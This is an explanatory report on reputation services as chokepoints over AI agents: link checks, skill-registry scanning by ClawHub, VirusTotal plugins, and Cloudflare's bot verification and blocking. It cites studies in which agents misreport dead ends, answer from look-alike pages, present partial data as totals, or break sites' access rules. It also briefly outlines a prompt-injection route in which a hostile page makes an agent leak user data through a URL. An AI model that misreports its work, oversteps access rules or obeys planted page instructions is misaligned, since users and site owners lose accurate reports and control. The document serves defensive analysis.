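# Centralized Reputation Services as Points of Control over AI Agents

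## What a reputation service is and when it gains power over agents

A reputation service is an organisation that judges links, files, tools, businesses or software agents and supplies its judgements to others. Most people who use the web already depend on one. Before a browser opens a page, it can check the address against a list of dangerous sites, such as Google's Safe Browsing list, and warn the user of a match. AI agents need similar protection because they open pages, install tools and spend money on a person's behalf, and website operators want to know which agents to let in. If a few organisations supply most of these judgements, their influence over what agents can reach goes well beyond warning people about malware.

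### The parts of a check

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* defines AI agents as software that can plan, reason and act with varying degrees of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applies a stricter test, under which a system must work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. Reputation matters because agents can change things outside the conversation. An agent that reads a fraudulent page may pay the fraudster, whereas a chatbot may give a bad answer. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs the agent filled in the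 saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

Engineers worked out the parts of a reputation check for email long before AI agents came into use. *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) describes a client that asks a service about a third party. The service returns a rating, typically between 0 and 1, of how strongly it agrees with a particular claim, such as that a restaurant serves good food. In the paper's email example, a separate filter on the recipient's side combines the rating with other evidence and decides what to do with the message.

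A verdict is one such reply, whether a number or a label such as "malicious". A feed is the stream or database through which a service delivers its verdicts to software. The enforcement point is the software that acts on a verdict. It can be a browser, the runtime that executes an agent's steps, a catalogue of tools, or the network in front of a website. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes the component that computes access decisions from the one that enforces them.

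Judging, deciding and enforcing are separate jobs, and deciding is often overlooked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats it separately by distinguishing an agent's reputation, which is a public record, from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the task. A cautious buyer might require a score of 0.9 for a medical device but accept 0.6 for a doormat. But if every buyer's software ships with the same threshold and nobody changes it, the service's score determines every buyer's decision. Borenstein and Kucherawy warned in 2013 that bringing in a third party means "ceding some amount of control" to it.

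### Two directions of checking

An agent can use a reputation service to check whether a link, a tool or a seller is safe. A website, or a company acting for it, can also use one to decide whether to serve the agent.

Agents are harder to judge than links, because a link has an address whether or not its owner cooperates, while an agent often carries no label. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose to third parties by default that they are AI. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, notes that voluntary identification schemes do not address agents that don't join them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a reputation mechanism also depends on persistent identity, since an agent with a bad record can otherwise return under a new identity.

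A valid signature shows that a name's owner is using the name, but someone still has to judge whether the owner is worth listening to. Borenstein and Kucherawy observed that bad actors tend to adopt email's signature scheme faster than honest senders do, hoping that recipients will read a valid signature as a sign of good character.

### One purchase, four checks

Suppose a washing machine has stopped draining, and its owner tells an agent to buy a replacement pump for no more than 60 euros.

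An agent finds a link to a parts dealer in a repair forum, and its software looks up the address before loading the page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one version of this check, in which OpenAI both judges the address and enforces the result. It looks for the exact address in an index of public pages. If the address is missing, either the user sees a warning or the agent looks for another site. The user may still visit the dealer after a warning, but if the agent moves on, the dealer loses a customer who may never have heard of it.

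Next the agent looks for a skill, a package of instructions and sometimes code, that will help it read the manufacturer's parts diagrams. A security firm scans the skills in the registry the agent searches, and the registry enforces the firm's verdicts by hiding any skill the firm flags. A hidden skill doesn't appear in the search results, so the refusal may leave no trace. The agent works from photographs instead and may order the wrong pump.

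Suppose an agent is buying a part that two dealers stock. A rating service scores one dealer at 0.82 and the other at 0.64, and the agent's runtime ignores any dealer below 0.7. The runtime's cutoff turns the service's score into an exclusion. The excluded dealer receives no message and has no decision to appeal.

Relying on a good score carries a different risk. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments between agents, discusses ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open agent registries. The standard's contracts went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *AgentValve* cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that feedback in these registries rarely includes declared evidence of an actual interaction, and that manipulating a score costs very little. A buying agent that pays on the basis of such a score alone can put any sum at risk, because the rating doesn't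 limit the loss.

Then the agent opens the chosen dealer's page and is itself checked. Many shops use a content delivery network, a company that relays a site's traffic and can filter it. The network sorts the visitor into a category, perhaps with the help of a cryptographic signature on the agent's requests, and admits or refuses it. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from 15 September 2026, on domains new to its service, Cloudflare blocks visitors in its "Agent" category by default on pages that display ads. Cloudflare reasons that pages with ads are meant for people, which makes more sense for a newspaper than for a parts shop. If the pump dealer's domain is new to Cloudflare, its page displays ads and it never changed the setting, Cloudflare classifies and blocks the agent, and the dealer loses a paying customer without having decided to refuse the agent.

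### How a verdict can be wrong

Suppose the rating service has looked at 100 parts dealers, of whom 10 are frauds. The figures are invented.

| | Service flags | Service does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent dealers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest dealers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All dealers | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The 9 honest dealers that the service flags are false positives, and the 2 frauds it misses are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the service flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 8 of 17, or 47%, so more than half of the dealers it flags are honest.

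Precision drops further when harm is rare. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 1 in 100 dealers is a fraud, the service will flag on average 0.8 frauds and 9.9 honest dealers per 100, so its precision is about 7%. A vendor's claim to be "90% accurate" therefore means little until the vendor says which of these shares it measured and how common the harm was.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. A false negative hurts the owner of the washing machine, who will notice when the pump doesn't arrive, while a false positive hurts an honest dealer, who may see only that orders are down.

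### Why a verdict binds an agent more tightly than a person

People override warnings fairly often. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, 2014) found that users overrode a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings but consistently obeyed them on sites they had never visited, so the overrides must have come mostly from people returning to a site they knew. Some of them surely opened an infected page. But when the warning was a false positive, the user had grounds to doubt it and at least knew it had appeared.

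An agent's user may not know any of this. Iqbal notes that browser safeguards are designed on the assumption that a person performs each action and sees each page. When an agent does the browsing, the user depends on the agent's report, which varies a lot in quality.

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against paywalls, login walls, bot defences, dead links and other barriers. In its simulated web, task success fell from 89.4% with open access to 43.7% behind barriers. On tasks where the agent had no legitimate route to the answer, the models reported the dead end honestly 58% of the time on average, from 19% for MiniMax-3.1-Flash to 88% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The other 42% is not all concealment, because an agent also fails this measure if it misdiagnoses the barrier or breaks a site's access rules. Agents often failed by answering from a look-alike page on the same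 topic. The simulated search engine deliberately ranked look-alikes high, so the rate of this failure may be lower on the open web. *ClawBench* (2026) records a similar failure on live sites. An agent told to apply for a flat through Zillow, a property site, could not get past a bot check and went to a different rental site, where it did not submit anything either.

An outright refusal tends to be visible in an agent's final answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs and compared the final answers with the truth. When the system denied permission outright, 78% of runs ended in what they call honest failure, meaning the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result. When a tool returned only part of the data and raised no error, 38% ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent added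 up half the rows of a table and presented the sum as total revenue.

These experiments involved files, databases and a local web server. Nobody has shown that reputation verdicts produce the same percentages, but the mechanism seems likely to carry over. If a service returns "blocked, suspected fraud", the agent has a reason it can pass on. If the service deletes the dealer from a list before the agent reads it, the agent will probably present the remaining dealers as the whole market. Operators should therefore worry more about silent filtering than about refusals.

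Agents are tightly bound by software outside the model. If the runtime blocks a page, the model cannot load it by trying again. This does not mean that agents are more obedient than people. When Liu and colleagues replayed barriers from real websites, agents broke access rules in 17.7% of episodes. Developers also have some control over whether the user hears about a refusal. In the simulated web, adding access rules and a reporting checklist to the system prompt raised honest reporting by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 68% to 83%.

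### When a service becomes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point that most traffic must pass through, so whoever controls it can deny access to many parties at once. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham describes a "chokepoint effect" when a third party has unavoidable access to communications and can shape or deny what others do. A reputation service gains that power when it has few substitutes, software enforces its verdicts automatically, and the people affected have no practical way around it.

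To judge whether a service has substitutes, Nottingham suggests asking what stops users from switching to another provider or using several at once. Having five vendors gives users little choice if all five resell one feed. Enforcement is automatic when a verdict becomes a refusal without anyone considering it, as when the runtime dropped the dealer at 0.64. The user and the dealer may not both have a way around the verdict. The user has one if a warning comes with a button to continue. The dealer has one only if somebody will hear an appeal or customers can reach the shop some other way.

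The power shrinks if any of the three conditions is missing. A dominant rating that people read and think about has the kind of influence a restaurant guide has. If software applies a spam list automatically but the list has a dozen rivals, a wrongly listed sender loses only some of its mail. When a near-monopoly issues a browser warning about a site, the site still keeps the visitors who click past it. Email comes close to meeting all three conditions. Nottingham observes that when a large mail operator decides that messages from a small one are unwanted, the small operator's ability to function suffers badly and it has little recourse.

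It is debatable whether Cloudflare's bot controls meet the conditions. *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, a July 2025 commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that they do, because the company keeps one global block list of AI bots, updates it unilaterally, and could close off millions of pages by default. Site owners can change the setting, but the person whose agent was refused at the pump dealer's page cannot, and may not know it exists. The answer therefore depends in large part on how many owners change the default, which can be measured.

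A single strong service can also be the better arrangement. Nottingham points out that concentrating a risky function can bring expertise to it and let the public focus its limited attention on one place. The fake Walmart store supports the case for a service that every shopping agent consults and cannot override. But the lookup that would have stopped that purchase could also become a means of controlling access, because a mistake or a quarrel with the operator could hide an honest dealer from every agent. Nottingham considers centralisation most worrying where people do not broadly regard it as necessary or beneficial, where nothing holds the operator to account, and where it gives some parties a favoured position that is hard to dislodge.

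## Listing the checks an agent makes before it acts

To find out which outside services can stop an agent, an operator has to check the agent's network log, which records the lookups its own software sends, and its configuration files, which show which services it holds keys for. Neither shows filtering that happened before the agent received anything, such as a registry hiding a skill, so the operator also has to read the registry's documentation.

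One way to list the checks is to follow an ordinary task from start to finish and note every link, skill, file and seller the agent touches. Different services supply reputation data for each kind of object. A service with extensive data on malware may have none on whether a parts dealer ships what it sells.

### Links

OpenAI built its link check to stop agents from leaking user data through the URLs they load. For example, a hostile page might get an agent to load a URL on the attacker's server with the user's email address added to the end. The attacker could then read the email address in the server's log. The user may never notice, because the agent may make the request while loading an image or previewing a link.

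OpenAI reasoned that an address which already exists on the public web, independently of the conversation, is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler with no access to conversations, accounts or personal data records public addresses, much as a search engine does.
2. When an agent is about to fetch an address on its own, software compares the whole address, and not just the domain, with that record.
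3. If the address matches exactly, the agent loads it.
4. If it doesn't match, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

OpenAI had two objections to relying on a simpler design that would let agents open only well-known sites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes use a link to a trusted domain to send the agent to a hostile server. People also visit many smaller sites, and a strict list would raise so many false alarms that users would learn to click through them.

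A security researcher who reported the leak to OpenAI in 2023 adds, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, that the index is OpenAI's own and that an address typed by the user apparently counts as safe for that chat. The researcher also warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and so might not use it. An operator should therefore list the check separately for each product. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by March 2026 the check covered page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a research agent.

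A match shows only that the crawler has seen the address before. OpenAI does not promise that the page is truthful or free of instructions meant to mislead the agent. The fake Walmart store that fooled Comet would pass once the crawler had recorded its address, so an inventory should list this check as protection against leaks, not fraud.

Exact matching disadvantages new pages most. A product page published this morning may not be in the index yet. A shop's search results page may never be indexed, because its address contains the search terms, and an agent searching for a pump's part number may be the first visitor to request that address. Site owners who block crawlers probably keep their pages out of the index too. It is hard to tell how often sites lose visits this way. In March, OpenAI described the trigger more narrowly, as a sign that information from the conversation is about to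 reach a third party, and called such cases rare.

Some browser agents also refuse whole categories of site. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes an extension that lets the Claude model operate a user's browser. The extension blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and it asks the user before opening a financial site. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice, however, lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. One of the two is probably out of date, and trying to open a bank's home page with the extension would show which. Anthropic names no outside supplier for its lists and says it has probably missed some sites.

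The extension can behave differently between organisations because administrators can add their own lists of permitted and forbidden sites. If an organisation has turned on the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the extension can't open any site until an owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

Chrome checks sites with Safe Browsing, according to Google, and Anthropic's extension runs inside Chrome, so the check presumably covers the pages the agent opens. A browser built around an agent may lack this check. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Browsers* (2025) asserts that new AI browsers such as Comet, Atlas and Dia lack core protections found in Chrome and Edge, including the one against malicious addresses. Palo Alto Networks sells security products to companies and was making a blanket claim about quite different browsers, so its claim is little more than a reason to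 test them.

The operator of any browser agent, including those built into Chrome and Edge, needs to know whether the agent consults Google's Safe Browsing, Microsoft's SmartScreen, or a private list, and whether it stops at a warning or clicks through it. The operator should be able to find out both by sending the agent to a harmless page designed to trigger the warning.

### Skills and tools

ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) cites an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. In February 2026 OpenClaw responded by sending every published skill to VirusTotal, a Google company according to The Hacker News. VirusTotal collects the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines, along with reputation data on addresses and domains.

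According to OpenClaw, ClawHub first packs a skill's files into an archive in a fixed way, so that identical contents always produce an identical archive. It then computes the archive's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes, and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed that archive with Code Insight, its AI reviewer, ClawHub uses the existing verdict. Otherwise it uploads the whole archive.

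Code Insight runs on Google's Gemini model. It reads SKILL.md, the file that holds the skill's instructions, and then any scripts the skill refers to. It reports what the code does, such as whether it downloads and runs other programs, reads sensitive data or steers the agent towards unsafe behaviour.

| Verdict in February 2026 | What ClawHub did |
|---|---|
| Benign | Approved the skill automatically |
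| Suspicious | Added a warning and left the skill available |
| Malicious | Blocked downloads at once |

ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily, in case one that had looked clean turned out to be harmful. The block applied to downloads, and OpenClaw's announcement did not mention removing copies already installed. An operator who relies on the daily scan should therefore find out whether a changed verdict affects installed copies.

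In this first version, VirusTotal's result effectively determined the decision. By June, OpenClaw was using it as one of several inputs to ClawScan, a reviewing agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ClawScan also read the results of ClawHub's own search for risky code patterns and of SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive powers. It considered these results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, then issued the final verdict. A SkillSpector finding could not block a skill by itself.

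Koc and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenClaw or NVIDIA, published the verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. ClawScan had marked 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. No scanner reported a problem with 50 of the 206 malicious skills, so ClawScan must have relied on the other context. One skill was labelled malicious because it openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry may well want to refuse such a tool, but a user who reads "malicious" will probably think of a virus. An inventory should therefore record how a service defines its labels.

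VirusTotal later disappeared from the process, but it is hard to say when. In mid-June ClawHub's *Security Audits* page still described VirusTotal's contribution as "malware telemetry". OpenClaw also publishes ClawScan as a tool, with a saved configuration meant to match what ClawHub runs. That configuration included VirusTotal in the release of 24 June, documented in OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), but OpenClaw had removed VirusTotal by the release of 17 July. Yet on 21 September OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page still listed VirusTotal, along with a new Tencent scanner, A.I.G. By 25 November OpenClaw listed only SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawHub's own risk analysis. OpenClaw seems not to have announced the change. An operator who filled in a form in February and never updated it would now have the wrong supplier and the wrong judge on record, so every entry needs a date.

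A skill can also be rejected because of a scanner's limits. A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so until Tencent fixes this, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains one, even if the skill is harmless.

OpenClaw's installer enforces the checks on the user's machine. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes different rules for different installation routes. The installer refuses community skills that ClawHub has marked malicious, but if the verdict is "review", it prints the findings and continues installing. Skills from official publishers bypass the check. Skills that ClawHub lists from another catalogue, skills.sh, are labelled "Not scanned by ClawHub", and skills copied directly from a Git repository or a local folder do not pass through ClawHub's scanners. The statement "ClawHub scans our skills" would therefore be wrong for any agent that uses more than one of these routes.

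A verdict is also of little use if the installer fetches something other than what the service scanned. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) describes a flaw, published in April, that let OpenClaw install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing integrity checks.

### Files

Agents also download documents, write scripts and unpack archives, and few of these files pass through a registry. Two small plugins check the files themselves against VirusTotal's verdicts. VirusTotal presented the plugins on its blog as community projects rather than official releases. Their developer published them through the GitHub account of a personal AI agent.

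VT-sentinel, made for OpenClaw, watches the folders the agent uses, including downloads and workspace, and checks files as they appear. It can quarantine a file that VirusTotal has identified as malicious and stop a suspicious program from running. By default, it sends only the hash of an instruction file, so private prompts stay on the machine. It uploads PDFs, office documents and unknown archives only with consent.

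The other plugin, hermes-virustotal, is for an agent called Hermes. When the agent writes a file, the plugin computes its hash and attaches any information VirusTotal has about it. Before each call to the model, the plugin automatically adds a short summary of recent files and verdicts to the model's input. By default the plugin fails open, so the agent keeps working if VirusTotal is unreachable. An operator can turn on hard blocking, but it applies only to files whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged, and an attacker can get a new hash by changing one byte.

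VirusTotal also runs an official lookup service for agents that reports on files, URLs, domains and IP addresses. It allows each agent 60 queries a minute and 1,000 a day, and repeated lookups count toward these limits. A busy agent that checks every link could run out by the afternoon, and its own software would then determine whether it continues without an answer. VirusTotal warns that a file that is unknown or has no detections is not necessarily safe.

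Uploading files also raises a privacy question, because VirusTotal shares them with the security community and its partners. Under its official instructions, agents should upload files only when the user explicitly asks. The Hermes plugin automatically uploads program files, but never scripts or plain text. Operators need to know which policy applies before an agent handles unreleased software.

Some catalogues show the same verdicts to people. Since October 2025, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, has displayed VirusTotal's results beside its files (VirusTotal, 2025). This helps a person viewing the page, but an agent that downloads the file directly may not receive the warning, so the operator has to test whether it does.

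### Counterparties

Some services sell a trust score for the party an agent is about to pay. The agent's payment software sends the seller's domain name or account identifier to the scoring service and pays a small fee for the reply. The software then compares the score with its threshold and pays, stops or asks the user. It is unclear how often agents buy these scores or how often a low score stops a purchase. A vendor's count of lookups would not show how often scores stop purchases, because the software can request a score and ignore it.

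Prompt Security's add-on for ClawHub, *clawsec-clawhub-checker*, applies the same kind of threshold to skills. It scores each skill out of 100 and requires at least 70 by default. In its sample warning, a skill scored 45, partly because VirusTotal's Code Insight had flagged it and partly because its author had published nothing else. The user has to approve the installation explicitly.

A score can look independent but depend on another service's verdict, so the form listing an agent's checks needs a space for upstream suppliers as well as for the name on the product. Requiring an author's earlier work to meet a threshold also penalises newcomers, who may be honest. Both problems would matter for a score of sellers.

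VirusTotal's domain report can replace part of a seller check because it may show that a shop's domain has spread malware, but it cannot establish that the shop will send the pump. The operator should also note which identifier the service assessed, because a clean record for a domain does not cover the bank account named on the checkout page. Open registries such as ERC-8004 also provide ratings, but with the weaknesses that *AgentValve* described.

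### Comparing the designs

These checks differ most in how they treat something that nobody has judged yet.

| Design | Treatment of an unknown item | Who is likely to bear the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Lets it through | The user, if it is harmful | Claude in Chrome's blocked categories |
| Allowlist | Stops it | An honest newcomer | An administrator's list of approved sites |
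| Public index | Warns, or sends the agent elsewhere | The owner of a new or unlinked page | OpenAI's link check |

An agent that handles patient records and needs only five internal tools can use an allowlist, and Anthropic recommends a restrictive one to organisations with sensitive data. A shopping agent with an allowlist would soon be useless except at the largest shops. It probably needs a blocklist for known fraud and a separate limit on how much it can lose to fraud that isn't on the list.

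The same verdict can advise or block depending on whether a person is present. OpenClaw lets an operator set an installation policy that returns "allow", "warn" or "block". When a person is at the keyboard, a warning shows the findings and asks them to type the skill's name to continue. When a script runs the same command unattended, the warning stops the installation unless someone has approved it in advance. The operator should enter both outcomes on the form, since a demonstration with someone at the keyboard may not show that a warning can block an unattended installation.

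A remote lookup can use information added to the service an hour ago, but it reveals what the agent is about to open and requires a connection and available quota. A local list works offline and reveals nothing, but it goes out of date. Hash lookups fall in between on disclosure, since they reveal which known file the agent has without sending its contents.

Signatures allow another local check. NVIDIA signs some agent skills so that a developer can confirm, after downloading one, that every file is authentic and unchanged. This would catch a file altered in transit but miss a skill that was badly designed when NVIDIA signed it, so a signature complements a reputation check and can't replace it.

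### An inventory form

The form below describes a hypothetical version of the agent that searched for a washing-machine pump. It runs on OpenClaw with VT-sentinel installed and VirusTotal's official lookup service connected. It uses one skill from ClawHub and another from a Git repository, and its owner has capped the purchase at 60 euros. The entries are based on the services' documentation as of late November 2026.

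| Object | Who judges, and on whose evidence | What leaves the machine | Effect of a bad verdict | If no verdict arrives | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | VirusTotal | The address | None automatically: the model reads the report and decides | Not known | The owner |
| Skill from ClawHub | ClawScan, with evidence from SkillSpector and A.I.G | The skill's name and version | "Malicious" stops installation; "review" prints the findings and continues | Not known | ClawHub's moderators; the publisher, by uploading a corrected version |
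| Skill from Git | Nobody | The download request | None, unless the owner sets an installation policy | Installs | The owner |
| Downloaded file | VirusTotal, through VT-sentinel | The hash; for documents, the contents if the owner consents | VT-sentinel can quarantine the file or block the program | Not known | The owner, through the plugin's settings |
| Seller | VirusTotal, on the domain only | The domain name | None automatically | Not known; the 60-euro cap still applies | The owner |

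According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a publisher whose skill ClawHub has blocked can download the stored scan results. This makes a correction more realistic than after an unexplained refusal, but the pump dealer gets no such report.

The owner can fill in the cells marked "not known" by cutting the agent's connection to each service in a trial run and watching whether the agent stops, asks or carries on. Repeating the trial after every update is worthwhile, since the software's default may change even when the supplier's name stays the same.

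## Listing the checks that websites and merchants make on agents

An agent's owner can log every lookup the agent makes, but usually has to guess what checks a website makes on the agent. The pump dealer's site may return an error page or a CAPTCHA, or not respond, and the owner can't tell from this which company objected or why.

Before admitting an agent, a site may check its identity (who sent it), its authority (what a person has allowed it to do) and its conduct (how it has behaved so far). Different companies provide these checks, and passing one is little evidence that an agent would pass the others. A signature might prove that a request came from a well-known agent company without proving that the owner of the washing machine agreed to spend 60 euros, or that the company's agents slow down when a server is overloaded.

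### Identity: signed requests and registered names

Bots traditionally identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that the sender writes, and sites compare the sender's IP address with published lists. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, a Cloudflare post about shopping agents, warn that senders can fake these details. Cloudflare proposed an alternative called Web Bot Auth in May 2025. It works as follows:

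1. The agent's operator generates a pair of keys. The private key, which the operator keeps secret, makes signatures. The public key can only check them.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain.
3. Before each request, the agent's software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, such as the host name and path. It adds the key's identifier, a start time, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a value it uses only once.
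4. The software signs all this with the private key and puts the signature in the request's headers. A further header can point to the directory.
5. The site, or a network acting for it, fetches the public key, checks the times and the nonce, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and verifies the signature.

A thief who copies a signed request gets little use out of it. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature expires after one hour, and until then a website can detect the copy by its repeated nonce. But the signature covers only the host and path, so it would not reveal a changed quantity on an order form. A developer who wants that protection must also sign a digest of the form's contents.

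Web Bot Auth is described in a group of Internet-Drafts submitted to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols. The IETF set up a working group for it in 2025. A draft lapses after six months unless it is renewed. The IETF's *Web bot auth Glossary* (2025), for instance, was due to expire on 21 December 2025 and carried the usual notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Vercel, Shopify and Visa had nonetheless implemented the protocol by October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025). A buyer should ask a vendor which draft its product follows, and check that draft's stage in the IETF's public tracker before treating it as a standard.

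A valid signature proves less than some vendors suggest. Browserbase, which rents cloud browsers to agent developers, compares the signature to a passport and has written that Web Bot Auth will let it assert its customers' good intentions in a cryptographically secure way. But a government checks who someone is before issuing a passport, whereas anyone can register a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures. The signature also doesn't show whether the agent is still following its user's instructions, because the agent's software keeps signing requests even after a hostile page has hijacked the agent.

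When a platform signs all its customers' requests with one key, a site can recognise the platform but can't tell the customers apart. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser for agents, initially did this. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured, though these keys would not identify individual users.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) deals with the related problem of finding an agent and establishing who owns it. It ties the agent's name to an internet domain. The owner proves control of the domain and receives a certificate, and other software can look up the name and check the certificate. Domains are a sensible basis because nearly every business already has one. But GoDaddy, which helped create ANS and promotes it, sells domain names, so an adopter should ask what registration will cost and whether GoDaddy's competitors can run a registry on equal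 terms.

GoDaddy and Cloudflare announced a partnership in April 2026. Claw Times reports that it combines support for agent identity standards with Cloudflare's crawler controls, which GoDaddy is building into its hosting for more than 21 million small businesses. The crawler controls will probably affect more agents in the short run because they can block an agent, while an ANS name only helps a shop recognise it.

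### Conduct: Cloudflare's list of approved bots

Cloudflare has run the best-documented programme for judging how bots behave. It approves "verified bots", which include search crawlers and monitoring services, and has published the list since 2022. In January 2025, its *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's sampled traffic. Verified bots passed the company's default filters.

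In August 2025 Cloudflare took Perplexity, an AI search company, off its list of verified bots and added rules to detect the company's traffic. Cloudflare said that Perplexity did not respect site owners' preferences. According to *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026), the main accusation was that after sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests kept coming under the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page to answer a question a user has just asked, and that this is different from crawling the web to build a training set. It also accused Cloudflare of mistaking Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's.

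Part of this dispute was factual, and signatures would have settled only half of it, because a signature can prove that Perplexity sent a request but a missing one can't prove that it didn't. The other part was whether software running an errand for one person should obey robots.txt, the file in which a site asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages. A site owner can fairly argue that the visit uses the same server capacity and that nobody sees the ads. A user can point out that ordinary browsers have never consulted robots.txt. Cloudflare decided both matters itself, and its decision took effect wherever a site relied on the list.

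Later that month Cloudflare added a category for agents that end users direct. Lee's *The age of agents* explains that a "signed agent" must generally take its orders from an end user, sign its requests with Web Bot Auth and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Anchor Browser and Browserbase, whose traffic Perplexity said Cloudflare had mistaken for Perplexity's. Signed agents were still classed as bots, but the new category let site owners treat them differently from other bots. Cloudflare's own cloud browser, for example, signed its requests and always received a bot score of 1, which means that the visitor is certainly automated.

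On 30 October 2025 Cloudflare proposed a format for registries of agents. Each registry is a plain text list of the web addresses where agents' keys can be found. A "card" for each agent adds details such as its operator's name, a contact address, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The format matters most to the argument, discussed below, over who should keep the list.

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare stopped treating verification as enough for a bot to get into a site. The site must now also allow the bot's category, so verified status is worth much less than before. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) lists three categories that customers on every plan can control: Search, Agent and Training. For each, the site owner can allow the bots, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with ads. From 15 September,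 new domains were to block both Agent and Training bots on pages with ads by default, and still allow Search bots.

Cloudflare dropped its planned block on Googlebot before it took effect, as Rijo reported in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026). The block would have applied because Googlebot, like some other crawlers, gathers pages for both search and training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) instead introduced an "Accountable" designation under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. A site can now stay in search results while asking these companies not to train on its pages. Google and Apple already honour such requests, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026). Rijo reports that Microsoft's Bing plans to honour the robots.txt version from early 2027.

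The change kept sites from accidentally disappearing from Google. It also suggests that the largest crawler operators can negotiate how Cloudflare treats them. The developer of a small agent instead fills in a form. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the dashboard does not show why an application failed, so the developer has to ask customer support.

On 16 October 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would keep watching bots after verifying them. Its system checks whether each bot obeys robots.txt and slows down after receiving an HTTP 429 ("too many requests") reply. Cloudflare will turn the results into a "trust band", a range showing how consistently the bot respects sites' preferences. Rijo describes the system as already running inside the company. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public statistics site, and later to let customers choose a threshold below which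 they treat a bot's traffic differently. It has not set a date for these thresholds.

These two behaviours are easy to observe, and a crawler that ignores them can be expensive for a site. They don't show whether an agent is committing fraud, however, since an agent paying with stolen cards may still obey robots.txt. The measure also reflects Cloudflare's side of its dispute with Perplexity, because an agent that reads a forbidden page for its user will presumably lose standing. A merchant may agree with that rule but should know about it before choosing a threshold.

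Cloudflare published two posts in November 2026 about personal agents, which it defines as automations that take a person's instructions and control a browser or computer in the cloud. Its examples are OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published on 4 November, introduced tools for seeing and controlling these agents. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published the next day, explained the reasoning. A site that receives a personal agent can see which company runs it but not which customer is using it. If one customer misbehaves, the site may block everyone who uses the same agent, including, in an example Cloudflare had given earlier, honest people trying to order pizza.

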